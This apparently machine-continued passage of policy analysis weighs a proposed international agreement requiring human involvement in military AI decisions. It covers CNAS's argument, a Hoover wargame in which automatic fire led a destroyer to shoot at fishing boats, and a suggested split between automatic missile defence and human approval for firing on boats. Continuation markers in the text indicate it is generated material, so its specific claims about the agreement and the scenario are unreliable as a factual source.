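CNAS replies that the United States already has a policy on military AI, so its diplomats can promote responsible behavior without giving up capabilities. It also notes that 54 other countries support an international framework based on American principles. The channel is only for officials to report what has happened, and it does not affect how fast a ship can fire.

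The objection is stronger against a broad promise of human involvement. In Hoover's scenario, automatic fire made the carrier group more effective in combat. Some guns that defend ships against missiles can already fire automatically, since a person might not react in time. If the Shenzhen agreement covers every military decision that AI makes, the Navy would have to stop using automatic fire or argue that switching it on counts as human involvement.

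If the agreement covers only major military actions, the Navy would give up almost nothing. But it probably would not cover the accident in Hoover's game, in which a destroyer shot at a few fishing boats. A compromise might allow automatic fire against incoming missiles and require a person's approval to fire on boats and crewed aircraft, because missiles have nobody aboard and usually leave less time to decide than a fishing boat does.
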